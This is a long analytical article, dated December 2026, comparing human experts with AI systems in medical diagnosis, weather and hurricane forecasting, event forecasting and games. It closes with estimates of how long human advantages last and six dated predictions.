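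In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who had answered first improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's opinion, and made them worse in 12. Over-reliance may explain some of those 12, but when the AI is right far more often than the doctor, the doctor has more chances to go wrong by ignoring it than by following it. However, a doctor who accepted every answer would score the same as the AI, so doing better than the AI alone requires rejecting some of its answers, mostly wrong ones.

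Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer a person sees. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second, though their overall scores did not differ significantly. Anchoring on a strong AI can thus raise the average score, but it can also make the team miss right answers that only the doctor would have found.

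The AI seems to have anchored too. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers were already in the conversation and, judging by the transcripts, appear to have influenced its analysis anyway. A second opinion of this kind is less independent than it looks. It would be safer to hide the doctor's answers until the AI has given its own.

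In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of the advice also had a large effect on how accurately physicians diagnosed radiology cases. Two of the formats, a standard answer and a list of possible diagnoses, raised accuracy by only 5 and 2.5 points over no advice, and neither gain was statistically significant. Training may also help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors who took a course on using AI before the test scored 71.4% with AI, against 42.6% for doctors without AI. But that comparison combines the effect of the course with the effect of the AI.

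### Microsoft's study in *Science*

One of the widest published gaps between doctors and AI comes from a study that did not test doctors working with AI. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's tests of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built around a language model. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians using textbooks and online references correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

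*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file reveals each finding only on request. If the doctor or the AI orders a medical test that the file doesn't cover, the model invents a result consistent with the case, because a missing result could be a clue to the diagnosis.

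These conditions are closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, but they still favour the AI in some ways. The physicians were generalists working alone on cases that would often go to specialists. References mattered a lot too, since the physicians scored only 22% without them. The result is good evidence that MAI-DxO beats a generalist on such cases, but it provides no evidence on whether a doctor would improve or worsen MAI-DxO's answers.

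Physicians did advise Microsoft on the system's design, in which one language model plays five roles, including a doctor who argues against the leading diagnosis and another who vetoes expensive tests of little value. Nori and colleagues found that this arrangement raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. With OpenAI's o3, the most accurate version scored 85.5% while spending slightly less on medical tests than o3 with a simple prompt, which scored 78.6%. The gain came partly from other engineering, such as combining several of the model's answers, and not only from the physicians' ideas.

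Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with those physicians make independently. This study also would not test whether physicians and the system do better together, unless the researchers add a group of physicians who can use the system.

### Older models, short tasks and rare discoveries

Vaccaro's co-author Malone said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that it would be wrong to take their results as a reason to stop combining people with AI. Vaccaro argued that generative AI suits teamwork better than older systems because people can draft, edit and rework with it. The kidney trial suggests that a better model does not by itself solve the problem. Stronger models also outperform people on more tasks, and teams did worst on tasks where the AI was better than the person.

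Some evidence supports their optimism about creative work. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, groups tried to guess a hidden word and scored points for how close each guess was in meaning. Groups that mixed people and AI beat groups of only people or only AI. Groups of different AI systems reproduced some of the benefit, but not all of it. This is a stricter test than most because it measures whether a person adds more than a second, different AI would. But guessing words is very different from writing a novel or designing an experiment, and studies of generative AI often don't measure what the AI could do alone.

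Many of the participants in the older experiments were not experts. But the meta-analysis found no significant effect of participant type, and the specialists in the kidney trial still did worse than GPT-5, so expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough to make the team do well. Doctors in ordinary practice have information that these written cases leave out. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the AI in another study worked from text alone, while doctors must also consider images, sounds and how a patient behaves.

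A more basic objection is to the use of averages. A referee pointed out in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare, serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that this matters and proposed scores that weight each error by how serious it is. They also said augmentation is a suitable measure for such work.

Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and one of them does 100 times as much harm as each of the others. If each ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, the total is 119 units. A person who prevents the most harmful error but introduces 20 ordinary ones lowers the accuracy from 98% to 96.1% but reduces the harm to 39 units. An experiment that measured only accuracy would record this as a worse result.

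Rare discoveries are just as hard to detect. If, in one of every 1,000 cases, a person finds something valuable that the AI missed, an experiment with 100 participants and 30 cases each would include about three such finds. They would raise the average score by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. Short sessions also make such finds less likely. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study spent 10 to 12 minutes on a case, while Edwards says he spent thousands of hours on one game of correspondence chess.

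## Weather and event forecasters who correct machine forecasts

Most experiments on people and AI are short, but weather services have compared their forecasters with computer models for decades. The results depend heavily on which model the forecasters have to beat. Forecasters of world events have competed with AI for only a few years, and the best systems have already caught up with them on one leading test.

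### Rain and temperature

A weather model calculates how the atmosphere will change from its present state, and forecasters call its output guidance. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, by Novak, Bailey and colleagues, describes how forecasters at the center, which is part of the US government, edited guidance in 2012. To predict a day's rain, a forecaster studied measurements of moisture and instability, compared several models, and drew lines of equal rainfall on a map. Recent observations mattered most for the first 6 to 12 hours. Beyond 36 hours, the forecaster relied almost entirely on their own blend of the models.

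The center scores these maps against the rain that fell. For a threshold such as one inch in 24 hours,

$$\text{threat score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}.$$

If a forecast predicts an inch of rain in 100 grid squares, and 120 squares get it, including 60 of the predicted ones, the score is 60/160, or 0.375. Squares correctly forecast to get less than an inch don't count, because otherwise dry weather would make every forecast look good.

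The forecasters' next-day score roughly doubled between 1960 and 2012. From 1993 to 2012 it was 20% to 40% higher than the scores of the two main American models, and the lead stayed about the same even as the models improved. The score of one model, the Global Forecast System, rose from 0.14 to 0.25. In 2001 that model would have needed about 14 years to catch up with the forecasters at its long-term rate of improvement, and in 2012 about 13 years. The forecasters kept their lead partly because they were using the models. Their yearly scores correlated at about 0.9 with each American model's scores.

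| Forecast | Compared with | Period | Human improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inch of rain, next day | American models | 1993–2012 | 20–40%, roughly constant |
| An inch of rain, next day | European model | 2008–12 | 5–15%, rising |
| An inch of rain, next day | Corrected blend of models | 2012 | No clear difference |
| Highest temperature, 3–7 days ahead | Statistically adjusted American model | About 30 years to 2012 | Shrank, then about 5% in the last seven years |
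| Highest temperature, 5–7 days ahead | Corrected European ensemble | 2012 | Forecasters were worse |

The long decline in forecasters' advantage on temperature is partly due to the center's switch to a more modern statistical baseline in 1998.

An ensemble is a set of forecasts from different models or slightly different starting conditions. To correct its temperature forecasts, a program keeps a running average of past errors at each place, giving the latest error a weight of 2%, and subtracts that average from the next forecast. This corrects a model that is usually three degrees too warm in one valley without a person having to remember the error. Averaging the ensemble's corrected forecasts removes some of the remaining error. Baars, Mass and Albright note in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* that averages of statistical forecasts had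 already done well against people in 1990s forecasting contests.

Automatic correction works less well in unusual weather, where there are few past errors to learn from. People might still help then, like the observer in Meehl's example who knows about the broken leg. In 2012, when forecasters changed the statistically adjusted temperatures by at least 8°F, they reduced the error by about 15% on average, compared with about 5% for small changes. But they could also see the European model, which was better, so some of their best corrections may have come from it.

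The comparison with corrected guidance covers only 2011 and 2012, long before the current AI weather models. The Weather Prediction Center has continued its yearly comparisons with models, and *WPC Verification* gives the results through 2024. Stovern, Mahoney and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Extreme Precipitation Forecasts at the Weather Prediction Center*, found that the center's forecasts of extreme rain improved between 2012 and 2024. The models improved too, so this doesn't show that people were adding more.

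### Hurricanes

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center predicts where a storm's center will be and how strong its winds will be, up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with its best reconstruction of each storm. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the intensity error is the difference in wind speed. To allow for easy and hard seasons, the center also calculates skill,

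$$\text{skill} = 100\times\frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b},$$

where $e_f$ is the forecast's error and $e_b$ is the error of a simple program that knows only the storm's recent behavior and what past storms did. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official two-day track error averaged 53.4 nautical miles and the simple program's averaged 190.6, so the skill was 72%.

The 2025 hurricane season was the first in which the center used AI models in its forecasts. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecast with Google DeepMind's model on the same cases. Each cell of the table gives the official error first and DeepMind's second, with track errors in nautical miles and intensity errors in knots.

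| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 / 19.6 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 36 | 41.9 / 34.8 | 35.2 / 34.5 | 11.7 / 11.2 | 9.3 / 10.0 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 60 | 62.2 / 50.8 | 46.7 / 42.0 | 14.1 / 13.5 | 10.1 / 12.8 |
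| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

On Atlantic tracks, the official forecast lost at every lead time up to 96 hours, narrowly at 96, and won at 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, it won very slightly at 12 and 24 hours and lost from 36 hours on, by 22% at 120 hours. The 120-hour comparisons include only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts. Many of these are for the same storm a few hours apart, so the amount of independent evidence is even smaller.

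The official forecast did better on intensity. It beat DeepMind's model at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. In the Atlantic, it won at 12, 24, 96 and 120 hours, lost from 36 to 60, and tied at 72. Other models beat it at some lead times, but none did at every lead time. From 2023 to 2025, the forecasters were also better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. Most of that period came before DeepMind's model was available.

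An AI model can also forecast one aspect of a storm well and another badly. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European weather center's AI model also had lower track errors than the official forecast in 2025, but showed no skill at intensity. A forecaster who knew this could use its track forecasts and ignore its intensity forecasts. That advantage may not last, because the developers have since added a correction that cut the model's intensity errors by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, cautions that the correction does not yet cover the ensemble version that professional forecasters mostly use.

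Preliminary figures for 2026, which Lowry obtained from a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, show DeepMind further ahead. Up to 6 September, its track errors were as much as 30% lower than those of the official forecasts at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, where HCCA, an automatic blend of models, did best. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that DeepMind still led on tracks in both the Atlantic and the Pacific in mid-October. The Atlantic evidence is limited, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists only ten named storms there, one of which became a hurricane.

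The official forecasters also aim to avoid sudden changes. If a model's track jumps 100 miles and the forecaster moves the official track only 40, the forecast will be 60 miles off if the jump was right. But people planning an evacuation won't have to reverse their plans if the model jumps back six hours later. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors, but its early forecasts shifted far more than the official ones. The Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this stability, so the track errors understate how useful its forecasts are.

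### Superforecasters and the Brier score

Forecasters of elections, wars or prices usually state a probability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% probability, and eight happen. The squared error is $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ for each of those eight and $(0.8-0)^2=0.64$ for each of the other two. The score is the average, 0.16, and lower is better. A forecaster who said 95% every time would score about 0.18, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25.

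ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Half the overall score comes from questions on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and half from questions that a program generates from databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics. The test adjusts the score for question difficulty and now reports the adjusted score, $B$, as $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, so 0.16 becomes 60, and always guessing 50% earns 50.

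The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that superforecasters clearly led GPT-4.5 in 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, estimated that the remaining gap equaled about a year of AI progress and projected parity for November 2026.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above them on market questions. The company Lightning Rod, whose own model scored 67.7, reported in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that superforecasters still held first place overall with 69.3.

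The human score in this comparison comes from 2024, when the superforecasters last took part. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges the problem. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026, and no result has appeared.

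The adjustment for difficulty therefore matters a great deal. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (spring 2026) reports a Brier score on market questions of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. *The copier line* calculates that the superforecasters' adjusted score was about 0.060 by August, although they had made no new forecasts. New difficulty estimates are a likely reason. The human score on market questions is also based on only 57 resolved questions, so a small change in rank on them means little.

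Another objection, from a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post, is that the human score was the median of a crowd's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, while each AI entry was a single model. This applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

### The Metaculus comparisons

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on new questions. A score below zero means that the bots did worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results for four quarters:

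| Quarter | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The bots showed no sign of catching up over that year, though the intervals are wide. They have done better since. In a general Metaculus tournament that ended in January 2026, an AI system called Mantic finished fourth, ahead of 99% of the human entrants. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale and top professionals 36, and that the systems would catch up in about six months. The 31 is an extrapolation from older results, and several people in the field told the blog's author that it was probably too low. The professionals may still be slightly ahead, but no recent contest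 has tested this directly.

### Would adding people help?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether superforecasters improve a current AI system's forecasts. The closest evidence compares forecasts with market prices, which the forecasters on ForecastBench could see. *The copier line* finds that none of the hundreds of entrants reliably beat the price, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, measures how much combining a forecast with the price improves on the price alone. The AI models it tested added almost nothing, and the superforecasters added at least ten times as much.

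These findings are compatible because a forecast can improve an average without being the best one in it, if its errors differ enough from the others'. But the second finding rests on a single round of human forecasts from 2024. Byun and Wilder found an error correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, which is less encouraging for people. With errors that similar, a person can improve an average only if their typical error is at most about 4% larger than the model's.

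### What the two records measure

Human weather forecasters beat individual models for decades, but their lead was much smaller against a well-corrected blend of models. In hurricane track forecasting, the shift toward machines was more sudden. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reports that the official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024. A year later, a model in its first season beat the official forecasts at most lead times. On world events, AI systems went from well behind human forecasters to roughly level with them on ForecastBench in about a year.

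The two records measure different things, however. Weather forecasters see the models' output before they issue an official forecast, while ForecastBench compares today's AI with people who answered in 2024. Superforecasters who used today's AI might do considerably better, or they might make the AI's forecasts worse, as the doctors in the kidney trial did with GPT-5's diagnoses.

The weather records don't show how much of a forecast's accuracy came from the forecasters and how much from the guidance they used. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the Hurricane Center has used DeepMind's model in its official forecasts since 2025. When the official forecast beats a model, the forecaster may have had a good idea or may have followed a different model that happened to be right. When it loses to a model, copying that model would have given a smaller error,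 but nobody could have known in advance that DeepMind's would be the best in 2025.

A service could measure what forecasters add by recording each one's prediction before and after they see the model guidance, and comparing both with an automatic blend of the same models. The existing comparison with HCCA, an automatic blend, comes fairly close to this. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts had about the same skill as HCCA and the other leading blends. In 2025 alone, they beat HCCA at every lead time except five days, with a margin of about 6% at two days. That 6% may have come from the forecasters' own judgement, or from their giving more weight to DeepMind's new model.

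## How long human advantages have lasted, and a forecast

The US Hurricane Center's forecasters lost their last lead on Atlantic storm tracks about a year after they first competed with a strong AI model. In Go, people were still winning with ring attacks seven years after a program beat the top-ranked player. The table shows how long the human advantage has lasted in these and the other dated cases, counting from the year a system became strong to the year the advantage ended, or to 2026 if it hasn't ended. An asterisk marks a date that is a judgement.

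| Task | System strong | Last documented human win | Advantage closed | Years | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at an hour or two per game, with an engine | 2006 | 2008* | 2017 | 11 | Stronger engines |
| Correspondence chess, with an engine | 2006 | 2017 | 2022* | 16 | Stronger engines |
| Shogi | 2013* | 2015 | 2017 | 4 | Stronger programs |
| Odd bet sizes in two-player poker | 2017 | 2017 | 2017 | 0 | Nightly repairs |
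| Heuristic programming contests | 2025* | 2025 | 2026 | 1 | Better general models |
| Atlantic hurricane tracks | 2025 | 2025 | 2026* | 1 | A better weather model |
| Judging chess fortresses | 2006 | 2025* | Still open | 20 | – |
| Ring attacks in Go | 2017 | 2024 | Still open | 9 | – |
| Protein structure prediction | 2020 | 2024 | Still open | 6 | – |
| Improving mathematical records set by AI | 2022 | 2026 | Still open | 4 | – |
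| Diagnosing lung disease, with an AI program | 2025 | 2025 | Still open | 1 | – |
| Designing protein binders | 2026* | 2026 | Still open | 0.5 | – |
| Forecasting world events | 2026 | 2026* | Still open | 0.5 | – |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 2006 as the year when the best engine's rating (2902) first passed the best human's (Kasparov's 2851). Deep Blue's match win over Kasparov in 1997 doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) settles on 2017 as the year AI passed the best human Go players. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, that May, and by October a newer version had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him.

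Other dates are less certain. The end date for correspondence chess is 2022 because the first world final without a decisive game began that year, but humans could still be contributing something that draws don't show. Shogi programs beat teams of professionals in 2013, but no program beat a holder of the Meijin title until 2017. The 2026 date for protein binders is based on a comparison with competition entrants rather than a team of experts.

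The table leaves out RNA design and ARC-AGI-3, where people led only until AI systems matched them. In both cases the human advantage ended at the same moment the system became strong, so the closing time is zero by definition. The table also leaves out StarCraft II, because AlphaStar never clearly passed the best players, and Dota 2, because OpenAI retired its program within days.

### A simple estimate

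Suppose that every open advantage has the same constant rate $\lambda$ of closing. A case that closed after $t$ years then has likelihood $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$, and a case still open after $t$ years has likelihood $e^{-\lambda t}$. With $k$ closed cases and $T$ years of observation in all, the product is $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda T}$, which is largest when $\lambda = k/T$. The six closed cases contribute 33 years and the seven open ones 41, so

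$$\lambda = \frac{6}{74} \approx 0.081 \text{ per year}, \qquad \Pr(\text{lasts } s \text{ more years}) = e^{-0.081\,s}.$$

An advantage that is open today would have a 92% chance of lasting another year, a 67% chance of lasting five years and a 44% chance of lasting ten. Half of such advantages would close within about eight and a half years. Six closings are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the usual 95% interval for the half-life runs from 4 to 23 years.

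The estimate has worse problems. Nearly two thirds of the 74 years come from chess, and starting the chess rows in 1997 instead of 2006 would raise the half-life to almost 12 years. The estimate also assumes that every human advantage is equally likely to end in a given year, even though Libratus's developers filled gaps in its betting overnight, while chess engines have misjudged fortresses for decades.

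The table also has a selection bias. It includes a task only if somebody documented a human win after the machine became strong, so it omits tasks where people had nothing left to add, which makes the closing times look too long. An open case also stays open if nobody retests it. The newest Go network with a published ring attack dates from May 2024, and if a later one had fixed the flaw, the table would not show it. Undiscovered flaws bias the times in the other direction. KataGo's flaw, for example, went unnoticed for about three years.

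The rate has probably risen too. Up to 2024, four advantages closed in 62 years of observation, or 0.065 per year. Since then, two have closed in 12 years of observation, or 0.17 per year, which implies a half-life of about four years. Two closings are too few to establish a trend, but AI systems are improving faster now than when most of the chess data accumulated.

Flaws can also return in a new form. KataGo's developer trained it to resist three attacks, each within months, but new ring attacks then beat the repaired networks. In the table, all the ring attacks count as one open case. Counting the three repaired attacks as closed cases would raise the rate by nearly half, even though people could still beat the program.

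### How fast machines have improved

AI Impacts has measured how long programs took to improve from beginner level to the level of the best people, which is the period before the table begins. This took about 49 years in chess and more than 30 in Go. AI Impacts (2020) also gives over 30 years for English draughts, about 20 years for StarCraft programs to go from beginner to high professional level, and three years for image classifiers to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

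AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* uses the history of computer chess to argue against the idea that AI will pass from ordinary to exceptional human ability almost at once. That was a fair reading of programs built for one game at a time, but it is a poor guide to general models, which improve at many tasks together. On ARC-AGI-3, the best listed score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November.

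A more recent measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can finish on its own half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that on software and research tasks this horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. At seven months per doubling, it grows tenfold in just under two years.

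On that basis, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) forecast that in under a decade AI agents would independently do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. It added that the forecast would hold even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. An error that large would delay the trend by only about two years. Eighteen months later Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, reported that the latest models could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed" (*The Overhang*, 2026). Models that need guidance aren't working independently, but assuming that the gap closes at a constant rate still doesn't account for progress this fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

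OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents used by the company's researchers finished, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

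The odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks therefore nearly tripled in seven months. If they nearly tripled again, the success rate would reach about 71% in May 2027. But OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they have learned what agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If they now give agents harder work, the figures understate the improvement.

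The remaining 54% includes both tasks that nobody finished and tasks that an agent finished with help. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. In a survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development". The agents can be that valuable while humans remain central if a few well-timed interventions make a large difference. Li and colleagues describe their work on Grothendieck's constant in the same way.

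### Forecasts about human-AI teams

The essayist Gwern divides AI progress at any task into four stages, as described in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In the subhuman stage, people are better than the AI, and in the human stage, they are about as good. In the superhuman stage, the AI beats the best person, but a person using it can still improve its results. In the ultrahuman stage, nobody can improve them. Gwern predicted that chess would reach this last stage between 2011 and 2020. The Algorithmic Bridge says it did so in 2020, and the table gives 2017 for shorter games and 2022 for correspondence chess, so the prediction was about right.

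The Algorithmic Bridge also puts Go in the last stage, which is harder to defend. Even a beginner who knew about the ring attack could have saved KataGo from many of its losses to the attack program, though they would add nothing against ordinary opponents. A system can therefore be ultrahuman on average and still benefit from a weak partner in its worst cases.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the same sequence in software engineering. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports his view that engineers working with AI currently outperform either alone, but that this period may be "very brief". He cites chess as the precedent. By the table's dates, the centaur period in chess lasted at least 11 years, which supports his claim that such periods end, but not that they end quickly. Anthropic sells coding agents, so he has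 an interest in the forecast. The 2026 programming finals are better evidence for a short period, at least on tasks with automatic scoring, because OpenAI's system won easily a year after losing to one person.

The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett in March 2026 that he does not expect to be "useless" in five years, and that with such good tools he expects to be doing the best work of his life. His view is compatible with Amodei's forecast if the work changes from finding proofs to understanding them.

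### Why some advantages may last

The best-documented reason to expect more human wins is that KataGo's developers tried to fix its weakness and failed, even though they knew what to look for. A machine found that weakness, and in future people may contribute little beyond proving that someone can carry out the attack by hand. Even then, the weaknesses would remain, and human wins would be possible for as long as people could learn to exploit them.

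New problems also keep appearing, and AI creates some of them. OpenAI's unit distance proof, for example, left room for people to tighten its bound and apply its idea elsewhere. If people gain new advantages at a steady rate of $n$ per year, and each lasts $D$ years on average, they will have an average of $nD$ advantages at any time. With four new advantages a year, people would have 12 at a time if each lasted three years, but fewer than three if each lasted eight months. If advantages keep getting shorter, people could always have some but fewer and fewer of them, unless new problems arrive faster.

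Mollick thinks people should stop competing with AI at producing outputs, which he calls "a losing game", and rely instead on deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste and agency. He had a model make a film trailer for his forthcoming book, saw within seconds that it was more ominous than the book, and asked for a different kind of trailer. The model had a copy of the book, so he added no new information about the text, only his judgement of the tone and a decision about what he wanted.

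Decisions of that kind can remain with people as AI gets better, because the aim of a project is up to the person it is for. But they are not human wins as the table defines them, just as a client who rejects an architect's drawings has not out-designed the architect. Steering an AI system towards a fixed goal is a different skill, and the agents Pagel describes, which supervise other agents, already have some of it.

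When answers are easy to check, even a weak partner can help, but AI is also easier to train, so the failures that a person could repair become rarer. Checking is often harder than it looks. In the first round of First Proof, the AI models also produced, in Litt's words, "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the team had learned how hard it can be to check the results. Formal proofs remove most but not all of that work.

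### Why they may disappear

AI systems can search for the same improvements and flaws that people look for, and they do it faster. Sawin's exponent for the unit distance problem held the record for only a day. A developer could run such a search before releasing a result, which would leave people much less to improve. That should work well for a bound, where a better number replaces the old one. It works less well for a flaw in a program, because finding a flaw does not remove it, as KataGo's failed defences show.

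The gap in skill keeps growing after a machine passes the best people. Chess ratings are on the Elo scale, on which a player rated $d$ points below an opponent expects an average score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. In 2006 the best engine led the best person by 51 points, so the person could expect about 43%. By July 2020, according to AI Impacts, the best engine had a rating of 3558, which is 676 points above the highest rating any person has reached. The expected score is then 2%. (Engines and people mostly play in separate pools, so the comparison is rough.) When a team has to average two judgements or choose between them, a partner that far behind soon becomes a burden.

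This argument is weakest when the person knows something the AI doesn't, or when someone can check the answers. The gap matters most in tasks like chess, where both partners see the whole board.

People can also lower a human-AI team's results just by taking part. In his blog post *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, Aaronson raised the prospect that AI might beat any human attempt to improve on it at every task with a measurable goal. A reader objected that anyone with access to Stockfish could play exactly as well as it does. Gwern answered that even this is false, because centaur players have lost games by misclicking.

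The time that review takes is a bigger drawback than slips. Suppose that an AI gives six answers an hour, 2% of them wrong, and a person who catches every error can review one answer an hour. If each answer is worth one unit and each error does $L$ units of harm, the unchecked AI produces $6(1-0.02L)$ units an hour and the team produces one. Reviewing everything is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than about 42 answers are worth, as it might in medicine or aviation. Even in less critical work, a person could check only the answers most likely to be wrong, if there is a reliable way to identify them.

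### Six predictions

The probabilities here are this reference's own estimates, made in December 2026.

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A person without computer help beats a KataGo network released in 2026 or later, running at 4,096 visits or more, in a published game | End of 2028 | 65% |
| A paper improves a numerical bound that an AI system set after November 2026, appears within 90 days of that result, and credits people with the main idea | End of 2027 | 80% |
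| In the next public binder competition with laboratory tests and at least one autonomous AI entrant, the tightest binder comes from a team in which a person chose the binding site or starting molecule | End of 2027 | 55% |
| A randomised trial with at least 50 doctors finds that doctors using a general-purpose model from 2026 or later diagnose significantly more accurately than the model alone | End of 2028 | 15% |
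| The Hurricane Center's official Atlantic track forecasts for the 2027 season have larger two-day errors than the best single AI model | End of 2028 | 85% |
| The best AI system outscores superforecasters working without AI in the next human round of ForecastBench | End of 2027 | 70% |

The third and sixth predictions are void if nobody holds the event by the deadline. If all six probabilities are right, their expected Brier score is about 0.18, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

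The Go estimate starts from the rate at which human advantages have closed. An open advantage has an 85% chance of lasting two more years at the overall rate and a 72% chance at the rate since 2024. Ring attacks had also become easier to find by 2024. But the estimate is lower than either figure because somebody has to try one on a newer network and publish the game.

In most documented cases, people improved on AI systems' mathematical bounds within days or weeks. More such improvements seem likely, because the bounds in first proofs can usually be tightened and AI systems are setting more of them. The main risk to this prediction is that mathematicians will keep improving the bounds but let AI supply the main idea.

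Human-led teams and autonomous AI systems have roughly even chances of winning future binder design competitions. These competitions attract many human-led teams and few autonomous systems, which gives the best human-led entry an advantage even if the typical one is worse. Human entrants took the lead on the Nipah virus by targeting an unusual binding site, but Claude did much better on RBX1, and newer models may choose more varied sites.

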